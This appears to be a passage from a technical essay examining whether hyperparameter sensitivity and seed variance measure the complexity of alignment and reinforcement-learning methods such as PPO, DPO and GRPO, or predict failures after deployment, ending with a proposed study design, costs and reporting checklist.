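The details helped both algorithms on every task. On Hopper they added about 370 points to PPO and 420 to TRPO, while switching between the algorithms changed the score by less than 100 points. The comparison somewhat favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of details but took PPO's from OpenAI's code. They also tested PPO without clipping, its central idea. With details chosen by search, this version beat PPO without the details on all three tasks, although it scored 13% less than full PPO on Walker2d.

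*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) extended the list to 37 details, of which 13 apply to every task and 24 to particular kinds of task or network. It also collected scores for three revisions of OpenAI's code. On the game Breakout, the revisions scored about 275, 114 and 409, so even the official implementation isn't a single method.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 details recorded while reproducing OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. For example, programmers often use one token both to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a fixed length. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop writing. Huang and colleagues also found that the original paper had misprinted the formula for the reward model's starting weights, which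 was correct only in the code.

More recent work suggests the problem has persisted. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues ran five public implementations of PPO on 56 games (*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, 2025). Three played better than humans in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. When they repeated a published comparison with a different implementation of DDPG, two of the three outcomes they checked reversed.

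Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, examined seven open-source frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models. In one of them, NeMo-RL, a developer added Tang and Munos's corrected gradient for the KL penalty as an option in June 2025, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the correction automatic in every run with a KL penalty. The same KL coefficient can therefore have different effects in different versions of NeMo-RL. Pan also read 13 technical reports on large open-weight models, and only six stated that the developers had used any of 13 widely adopted techniques.

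A sweep cannot detect most of this hidden complexity, because a constant that is the same in every run adds nothing to the spread. OpenAI's PPO code sets epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, to $10^{-5}$, while the default in one popular library is $10^{-8}$. An ICLR Blog Track post points out that the PPO paper doesn't mention this value and the code has no option to change it, so a researcher could sweep every listed hyperparameter without learning that epsilon existed.

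### Tuning measured in bits

The claim is more plausible for tuning. Suppose that a share $p$ of the settings a developer might try works well enough. The written method leaves the developer with the whole range, and tuning narrows it to the part that works. Describing an outcome of probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, a standard result that *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains. By this reasoning, tuning has supplied

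$$I = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits that the description lacked. If one setting in 32 works, tuning supplies 5 bits, because five halvings reduce 32 options to one. Random search takes $1/p$ trials on average to find a working setting, so each extra bit doubles the expected cost of the search.

This argument comes from coding theory and is not an established way to measure alignment methods. The nearest precedent is from Arora and Zhang, who counted the words, equations and diagrams in a description, not the share of settings that work.

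The measure has advantages over counting hyperparameters. A hyperparameter that works at any value adds no bits, while one that works in only a thirty-second of its range adds five. If two hyperparameters each work in half of their range, independently of each other, a quarter of the combinations work and the total is two bits. The measure can also include luck, since a method that also fails with half of all seeds needs one more bit. Arora and Zhang allow about that much, because they count a training method as reproducible if it works for at least half of its random starting weights.

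Undocumented details can also be counted in bits once somebody has found them. Engstrom and colleagues tested four of PPO's nine details in all 16 combinations and concluded that three of the four were necessary for the highest reward. If so, only two of the 16 combinations can reach it, and the PPO paper left out at least 3 bits of necessary information. When Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, they tried four versions of what a paper could simply call "a KL penalty", and training was stable with two of them. Bits measure how hard it is to find a version that works, not how much damage the others do, so choosing a stable one takes only one bit even though a wrong choice could make training collapse.

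Bits also differ from spread. Suppose a method scores 60 at every setting that works and 20 at every setting that fails.

| Share of settings that work | Bits | Standard deviation across settings | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 in 32 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 in 32 | 5 | 7.0 | 38.8 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 1.2 | 40.0 |

The standard deviation is the same for a method that almost always works as for one that almost always fails, and it is smallest for the method that needs the most tuning. The average shortfall ranks the four cases correctly, but it barely changes between 5 bits and 10, even though the search takes 32 times as long at 10 bits. The share of settings that work is therefore a better measure of tuning than the standard deviation.

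### The share depends on the scale and the range

The share of settings that work depends on how the researcher spaces them, because a continuous hyperparameter has no natural list of values to count. Suppose DPO works only when beta is between 0.01 and 0.1, and a researcher sweeps from 0.01 to 0.5. If the researcher spaces the values evenly, the working share is 0.09/0.49, or 18%, which corresponds to 2.4 bits. Spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each value is a fixed multiple of the last, gives a share of $\log 10/\log 50$, or 59%, which corresponds to 0.8 bits.

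A third choice is to space the values evenly in $1/\beta$, which is reasonable because DPO's target margin is proportional to it. The table shows all three, along with a wider sweep.

| Range of the sweep | Even steps in beta | Even steps in log beta | Even steps in 1/beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 18%, 2.4 bits | 59%, 0.8 bits | 92%, 0.1 bits |
| 0.001 to 1 | 9%, 3.5 bits | 33%, 1.6 bits | 9%, 3.5 bits |

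DPO's apparent complexity ranges from 0.1 to 3.5 bits across the six cases, even though the method is the same in each. Rewriting the loss can also change this measured complexity, because beta partly acts as a learning rate.

The choice of scale can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose each has one hyperparameter, swept from 0.01 to 0.5, and the first method works from 0.01 to 0.05 while the second works from 0.3 to 0.5. With even steps, the first needs 3.6 bits and the second 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the first needs 1.3 and the second 2.9. Developers usually prefer logarithmic steps for a coefficient like beta, because doubling it tends to matter about as much at 0.01 as at 0.1. This convention is sensible, but it reflects how developers search rather than a property of the method.

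### Tuning that somebody else has already done

Good default settings make a method look simpler than it is. He and colleagues did no hyperparameter tuning for either of their models, so by the formula their recipe needed no bits. But they started from the default GRPO code in a popular framework, and took their training problems and answer checker from DAPO, an earlier project. They also used DAPO's clip-higher technique. PPO-style algorithms stop rewarding an update once it has changed a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion, traditionally 20% in either direction. Clip-higher raises the upper limit, which He and colleagues set to 28% and treated as part of the baseline.

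That may be a fair description of current practice. Pan found that clip-higher reached its first framework one day after the paper that introduced it, and that all seven frameworks now include it. A developer can use the result of DAPO's experiments by changing one line of a configuration file. However, a method's apparent complexity can then fall while the method stays the same, because other people have learned what works and put it into the software.

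Defaults can also differ from the published method. The paper that introduced GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.04, but TRL, one of the seven frameworks, sets it to zero by default. Two developers who report using GRPO "with default settings" may therefore have trained with different objectives.

ResNet-152 reused several procedures from AlexNet, the network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012. By Arora and Zhang's count, describing ResNet-152 to the sleeping expert takes 729 bits, or 426 if the expert already knows AlexNet. The description of a rival network, DenseNet-264, shrinks from 741 bits to 362. ResNet-152 is therefore slightly simpler than DenseNet-264 for an expert who doesn't know AlexNet, but more complex for one who does. Even with a careful count of the whole description, we have to decide what the reader already knows before we can rank two methods.

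### Other causes of a small or large spread

A procedure that returns the reference model unchanged gives the same result at every setting and with every seed. Its spread of zero correctly reflects its simplicity but isn't useful. A small spread is more misleading when a complicated method barely changes the model. In Kruzhilov's runs with the AdamW optimiser, DPO had almost no effect at betas of $10^{-6}$ or below. A sweep confined to those values would find a tiny spread, although DPO is as complex there as at a beta of 0.1. The DPO runs in the sweep by Ahrabian and colleagues that never improved on the SFT model would look steady for the same reason. Requiring a minimum performance solves this problem, since a setting that doesn't improve the model no longer counts as working.

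A large spread can come from noise in the test. Suppose every setting of a method produces a model that wins exactly half of its comparisons. A researcher scores each model on a fresh set of 500 prompts and accepts a win rate of at least 53%. About 9.7% of the settings will pass by luck, so the formula gives 3.4 bits of tuning for a hyperparameter that has no effect.

A spread in results can also come from the materials the developer gives the method. Huang and colleagues published all their code and used a single learning rate throughout, so few details of their four-seed runs were undocumented. Even so, two of their runs with a 1-billion-parameter model moved very far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Those models ran words together without spaces, and a separate model, GPT-3.5, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Both runs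 had achieved a higher value of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, so PPO had worked as intended.

The likely cause is the reward model. At this size, the reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is below the 50% expected by chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. A fragility score would count the result as fragility in PPO, even though the fault was probably in the reward it received.

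*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that the base model's initial distribution of answers strongly affects the outcome of reinforcement learning. So if a researcher repeats a method on several base models, some of the spread in results will come from differences between those models.

### Added steps can lower or raise sensitivity

A method that takes longer to describe may not be more sensitive to its hyperparameters. LN-DPO adds a step to DPO, dividing by the length of each answer, yet its results depended less on the hyperparameter setting. Ahrabian and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the log-probability ratios in DPO's loss, which vary more for longer answers. The comparison is uneven, because they swept beta over a much wider range for DPO than for LN-DPO. Normalising PPO's advantages is a similarly small addition, but all three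 forms of it raised sensitivity in the experiments by Adkins and colleagues.

A defender of the claim can explain LN-DPO quite well. Its inventor noticed a problem that developers would otherwise have had to correct by tuning, and wrote the correction into the formula. This made the method's description longer but reduced the tuning that the description leaves out. The change is usually worthwhile because the inventor writes the formula once, whereas developers may have to tune again for every new model.

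The same defence doesn't work for PPO, where the description got longer and the sensitivity also increased. The defender could reply that the most common form of advantage normalisation also improved PPO's best single setting, so more settings than before might reach a fixed performance target. But the conclusion would then depend on which formula the defender chose. Whichever formula is used, the two examples show that a researcher can't infer the length of a method's description from its sensitivity, or the reverse.

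### Comparing methods under fixed conditions

The best defense of such a score is that it can be useful without being an absolute measure. Researchers could agree in advance on a range, a scale, a budget of runs and a minimum performance, and then compare the share of settings that reach that minimum under each method. This comparison could show which method is more fragile without explaining why.

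The range should be set separately for each method, since DPO and SimPO use values of beta that differ by a factor of 20 or more. One workable rule is to sweep each hyperparameter on a logarithmic scale from a tenth of its recommended value to ten times that value. A hyperparameter that works across a tenfold band inside that range then needs one bit to specify, whatever its units. The sweep also has to include enough settings to detect a small working share. If one setting in 32 works, a sweep of nine random settings will find no working setting 75% of the time, and the smallest nonzero share it can measure is one in nine, or 3.2 bits.

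A developer could use such a score to compare how many trials random search will need to find a working setting for each method. If one method needs 3 bits more than another under these rules, the search will take about eight times as many trials.

But accepting this reply means giving up most of the original claim. The score now describes a method together with its recommended values, model, data and test, under rules that other researchers could reasonably have set differently. It measures how precisely a developer must retune an already tuned method, but not the work of finding the recommended values. It also misses undocumented constants that every run shares. To detect them, researchers would have to vary the implementation as well as the settings, as Hundal and colleagues did for PPO.

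## Whether the score predicts failure after deployment

A fragility score that doesn't measure complexity could still be useful if methods with high scores produced models that fail more often after release. The closest precedent comes from pretraining, where researchers have used runs on small models to predict problems in large ones.

### Small models and large instabilities

Teams training very large transformers, the networks behind modern language models, had reported instabilities at settings that worked for small ones. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of these instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate. In the first, the attention logits, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, grow so large that nearly all the weight falls on a single word and learning breaks down. In the second, the model's raw output scores drift far below zero, which happened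 even in a model with 2.4 million parameters. The remedies that other teams had developed for large models also worked on the small ones.

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted an instability before it appeared. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 early in training had diverged, meaning that its loss rose and did not recover. They fitted a curve to how this logit grew with model size and predicted that it would exceed 10,000 in a model with 4.8 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model, and it diverged, with its largest logit close to the predicted value.

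The study's successful prediction came from a measurement inside the network, not from the learning-rate sensitivity score. That score rose with model size, and faster with added layers than with wider ones, so a small model's score would understate a large model's. The study also measured only loss, and a model that predicts text very well can still help with a dangerous request.

Wortsman and colleagues also tested muParam, a technique that scales each layer's learning rate to its width. It kept the best learning rate the same as models grew, but it didn't lower sensitivity to the learning rate. They remark that lowering sensitivity isn't important in practice if the best learning rate doesn't change. A developer who already knows the right value can use it even if other values fail. For an alignment method, the corresponding question is whether a good beta or KL coefficient stays good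 on the next model, which a sweep on one model can't answer.

Later work has found limits to what small models reveal. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models of up to 5.2 billion parameters with 20 seeds per setting, using muParam. No run diverged on clean data, but some did when they inserted random tokens, and larger models diverged more often. A 35-layer model diverged with 3 of 20 seeds when 5% of the tokens were noise. A fragility score based on the clean runs would have been perfect, but it would not have predicted the divergence on noisy data.

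The warning level also depended on the cause of the instability. When the cause was a high learning rate, settings became unstable once the largest attention logit passed about 4,000. With noisy data the level was about 1,800, so a developer who waited for 4,000 would have missed those failures. Sequence length also matters. In *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025), training was stable on sequences of 512 tokens, the length Wortsman and colleagues used, but diverged at about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

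*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses learning-rate sensitivity to compare techniques and describes it as a proven proxy for stability at large scale. That description is too strong. Wortsman and colleagues showed that known remedies lower sensitivity in small models, but didn't rank techniques by sensitivity and then check which failed in large models.

Besides stability, small models can predict how a change in training data will affect a large model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that such changes affected the predictions of large models and of models up to 175 times smaller in much the same way, but that models 370 times smaller were poor predictors.

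Another approach is to look for warning signs within a single run, but results so far are mixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the size of the gradient gave little warning of sudden jumps in the loss during the training of a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after a numerical fault was deliberately introduced, the pattern of weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models and several statistical methods the first fifth of real training runs, and none could reliably identify the runs that would fail.

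Comparison with similar runs seems to help. Showing the language models related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), comparing a 1.8-billion-parameter run with a reference curve from smaller models revealed a software fault long before the loss visibly rose, which happened only after 90% of training was complete.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

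A small spread in scores on one test does not rule out a large spread on another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested them on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, on distorted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

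| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread on pixelated images was roughly 24 times the spread on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a very weak predictor of its performance on the distorted ones.

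Language models showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Their reliance on gender stereotypes varied much more. The correlation between a model's choices and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that the reward models used in RLHF are underspecified. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining seeds. On ordinary test data, the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time. The reward models also agreed less as RLHF went on, especially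 with a low KL coefficient, because the language model moved towards answers unlike those in the reward models' training data.

A developer can reduce this problem by measuring the spread on stress tests, such as unfamiliar jailbreaks, as well as on the usual test. But stress tests only cover the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

### The released model is a chosen one

Seed variance describes a run picked at random, whereas a developer usually trains several models, tests them and releases the best. If the test identifies models that really are better, a large spread can be an advantage. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a method that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5 would yield a model scoring about 65.8, while one that averages 62 with a standard deviation of 1 would yield about 63.2.

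A seed's advantage on one test set may not carry over to new data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes image classifiers that averaged 94.42% accuracy, while the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. The seeds that did best on half of the test images had no real advantage on the other half, so choosing the luckiest seed would not have improved accuracy on new images.

In other cases, a seed that scores well by luck on one test set also tends to score well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared seeds by how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an image wouldn't change the model's answer. The correlation between seeds' scores on two test sets was always at least 0.966 for handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.311 for images of frost on Mars. At 0.311, if scores follow a bell curve, choosing the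 best of five seeds on one test set improves the result on the other by only about 0.36 standard deviations on average.

A method's average is also of little use for working out how to attack the particular model a developer releases. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, which are standard wordings that can disguise any harmful request. The most effective template stayed the same in 67% of cases when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed changed. Safety testers therefore need to attack the released model itself, even if they have already tested others made by the same method.

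### Failures that every seed shares

A method can also fail the same way with every seed. D'Amour and colleagues call these failures structural, and mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the marks predicted the label in the training images, and retraining with a new seed would not remove the shortcut.

Eisenstein and colleagues found similar failures in alignment. They combined five reward models, hoping each would correct the others' mistakes. This helped, but all five shared some mistakes. Models trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats, and models trained to write accurate summaries made them too short. Further training can also do harm with every seed, as when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless questions and answers. Seed variance does not detect such failures because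 they change the average and not the spread.

The best evidence that seeds can predict errors also has this weakness. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with different seeds and counted how often each pair disagreed on unlabeled images. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so two runs were enough to estimate the error rate without labels for those images.

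They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the seeds are collectively calibrated, which means that when a given share of seeds chooses a label, that label is right in the same share of cases. Write $h_k(x)$ for the share of seeds that choose label $k$ for image $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\sum_k h_k(x)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\text{error}]$$

where the second equality requires calibration. Suppose 90% of seeds say "cat" and 10% say "dog". Two random seeds disagree 18% of the time. If such images show cats 90% of the time and dogs 10% of the time, a random seed is also wrong 18% of the time. But if every seed says "cat" and the image shows a dog, disagreement is zero and the error rate is 100%.

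Disagreement between models is more informative than the spread of their average scores. Two models that each misclassify 10% of images have no spread in their scores but could disagree on up to 20% of the images. Disagreement can also predict error on new kinds of data. When Jiang and colleagues trained pretrained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another, the disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate for nine of the 12 combinations. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that agreement between models can predict accuracy on unfamiliar data, but *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proved that a related pattern holds only under some conditions, including the kind of randomness the models share.

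For alignment, models that share a base model are probably far from calibrated. Chang and colleagues found that such models fail on nearly the same jailbreaks, so comparing post-training seeds would miss most of their failures.

### No direct test on alignment methods

No published study appears to have tested whether an alignment method's sensitivity or seed variance predicts its later failures on new data, in larger models or after further training. The closest evidence is a by-product of a comparison by Li, who trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems. The table compares each method's seed variance in the 1.5-billion-parameter model with its gain in the 7-billion-parameter model.

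| Method | Standard deviation over three seeds, 1.5B | Gain over the starting model, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.22 points | 5.5 points |
| SFT | 0.59 points | 0.6 points |
| DPO | 0.61 points | 8.0 points |
| KTO | 1.77 points | 4.4 points |
| SimPO | 1.78 points | 10.0 points |

KTO, another relative of DPO, learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The rank correlation between spread and gain is +0.5, so the less steady methods, which are lower in the table, tended to gain more. If spread predicted trouble, they should have gained less. The correlation is very weak evidence against spread predicting trouble, because with five methods one at least that far from zero would arise by chance 45% of the time. Three seeds also give poor estimates of spread, and accuracy in mathematics doesn't measure safety.

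The five methods' average accuracy didn't carry over to the larger model either, with a rank correlation of −0.9 between the two sizes.

The most encouraging result for reinforcement learning compares base models rather than methods. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained seven base models with a flawed reward that favored whichever answer the model gave most often. Every model eventually collapsed, but those that lasted longest also gained the most from ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Harsher hyperparameters brought on collapse sooner without changing the order of the models, so the test needed less compute. Like the high learning rates that Wortsman and colleagues used, this stresses a small run to predict the outcome of one that needs more compute. Researchers could try the same with alignment methods.

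A method's score may not even carry over from one base model to another. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that DPO's seed variance on a test of logic peaked at a beta of 0.006. At that value, the variance on several tests was 27 to 2,259 times as large for Mistral 7B as for Llama 2 7B, which makes the standard deviation about 5 to 48 times as large.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) takes a rival approach and predicts misbehavior from the training data. The researchers used one setting for each model across all datasets, and different datasets still produced different kinds of misbehavior. A score that doesn't depend on the data could not have predicted these differences. Because the settings never varied, the study doesn't show whether a sweep would have improved the predictions.

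### How to test the claim

A direct test would use many methods and would fix the scores before anyone looked for failures:

1. Choose at least ten alignment methods. Publish the formula for the fragility score, the ranges of the sweep, the safety tests and the definition of a failure.
2. Calculate every method's score on small base models.
3. For each method, pick one model as a developer would, by its test results, and a few more at random.
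4. Measure how often these models fail on new kinds of prompts and after further fine-tuning on ordinary data. Use the same settings to train a larger base model, and measure its failures too.
5. Rank the methods by fragility score and by failure rate, and compare the two rankings.

Fixing the rules in advance stops researchers from trying several formulas and reporting only the one that worked. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) is a good small example. The researchers set the thresholds of an early-warning rule using four reinforcement learning runs that had collapsed, then froze the rule and tested it on other runs. It detected all three new collapses of the same kind, 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Chang and colleagues likewise fixed their predictions, and how they would interpret the results, before each experiment.

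Spearman's rank correlation is a simple way to compare the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ methods,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With ten methods, the correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. With five methods it must be perfect, because a correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction happens by chance 8% of the time.

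Even a study of ten methods would reliably detect only a strong correlation between the score and failure after deployment. The true correlation would have to be about 0.8 for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If it were 0.5, the study would need about 30 methods to have the same chance. A null result would be only weak evidence against a relationship, since a measured correlation of zero with ten methods has a 95% interval of about −0.63 to 0.63.

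Noise in the scores makes this harder. Under the formula Chang and colleagues used to correct their correlations, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.5 if the fragility scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the failure rates have a reliability of 0.8. Extra seeds would help only up to a point, and the number of methods would still limit the study.

The most relevant precedent is research on why some neural networks do better than others on new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) ranked networks by different measures of complexity and checked each ranking against how much worse the networks did on new data than on their training data. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020) reports that the 2019 study trained over 10,000 networks and tested more than 40 measures, and warns that results from a small number of models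 can mislead.

Pooling different kinds of variation can also mislead. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that a measure can have a high overall correlation even if it works across learning rates but fails across batch sizes. In a study of alignment methods, every method might have a wider spread and more failures on one base model than on the others. Pooling the base models would then produce a high correlation even if the score couldn't rank the methods on any single base model. Researchers should calculate the correlation separately for each base model.

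Researchers should also check whether the fragility score predicts failures better than the average safety score. Methods with poor averages may both vary more across runs and fail more often after deployment. If so, a developer could skip the sweep and look at the average.

Failure rates need to be measured on several kinds of data because the ranking of methods may depend on the data. Omi and colleagues grouped their robot-control datasets by how people or programs had collected them. The rankings of algorithms in different groups had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.17, where Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. No single fragility score could predict two rankings that agree so little.

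### What it would cost

Testing 10 settings with 5 seeds on 3 base models takes 150 runs per method, or 1,500 runs for ten methods. Li's runs took about one GPU hour each, at roughly $3 an hour, so a study on models that small would cost about $4,400. If each run needed eight GPUs for a day, the study would take 288,000 GPU hours and cost about $860,000. Neither figure includes the cost of measuring the later failures or training the larger models.

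A staged version would need fewer than a third as many runs. Omi and colleagues' results support sweeping the settings first and repeating seeds afterwards. In 92% of their combinations of algorithm and dataset, results varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. In continuous control, most of the improvement from tuning came within the first 25 to 50 trials, although the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle.

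| Stage | Runs per method | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 random settings, one seed each, on one base model | 25 | Share of settings that work |
| The chosen setting with 10 new seeds, on the same base model | 10 | Spread and failure rate between seeds |
| The same setting with 5 seeds on each of two other base models | 10 | Whether the setting carries over |

This comes to 45 runs per method, but using fewer runs limits what the results can show. With one seed per setting, a failure in the first stage could be due to either the setting or the seed. Ten successes out of ten in the second stage would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 28%. The third stage shows whether one setting carries over, but not whether the whole sweep would give the same results.

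Using base models that differ only in their pretraining seed would cover a source of variation that repeated post-training misses. Developers can use existing models for this. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five sizes, though the largest has only 410 million parameters. The DataDecide models that Chang and colleagues used are larger.

Stopping unpromising runs early would save more money, but a developer might stop some that would have recovered and count them as failures. Zhao and colleagues found no reliable way to spot failing runs in advance.

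### What to report

Anyone who publishes a fragility score should include:

- the formula, ranges, tests and thresholds, and the date on which they fixed them;
- the result of every run, including those that crashed or that they stopped early;
- the worst run on each safety test, with examples of its answers, next to the released model's results;
- how they chose the released model, and its results on tests that played no part in the choice;
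- each run's answers to individual prompts, so that others can measure disagreement as well as spread.

Reporting the worst runs matters because an average can hide them. Most of the fifty PolyPythias runs trained very similarly, but a few were clear outliers. Final scores aren't enough either. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) found that models with excellent final performance could be very fragile during training. Publishing the training curves as well would let readers spot such cases.

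A study that reports its worst result should also report the number of runs. If a method fails in 5% of runs, a study with 45 runs has a 90% chance of including a failure, while most studies with 5 runs include none. Without that number, the more thoroughly tested method would usually look worse.
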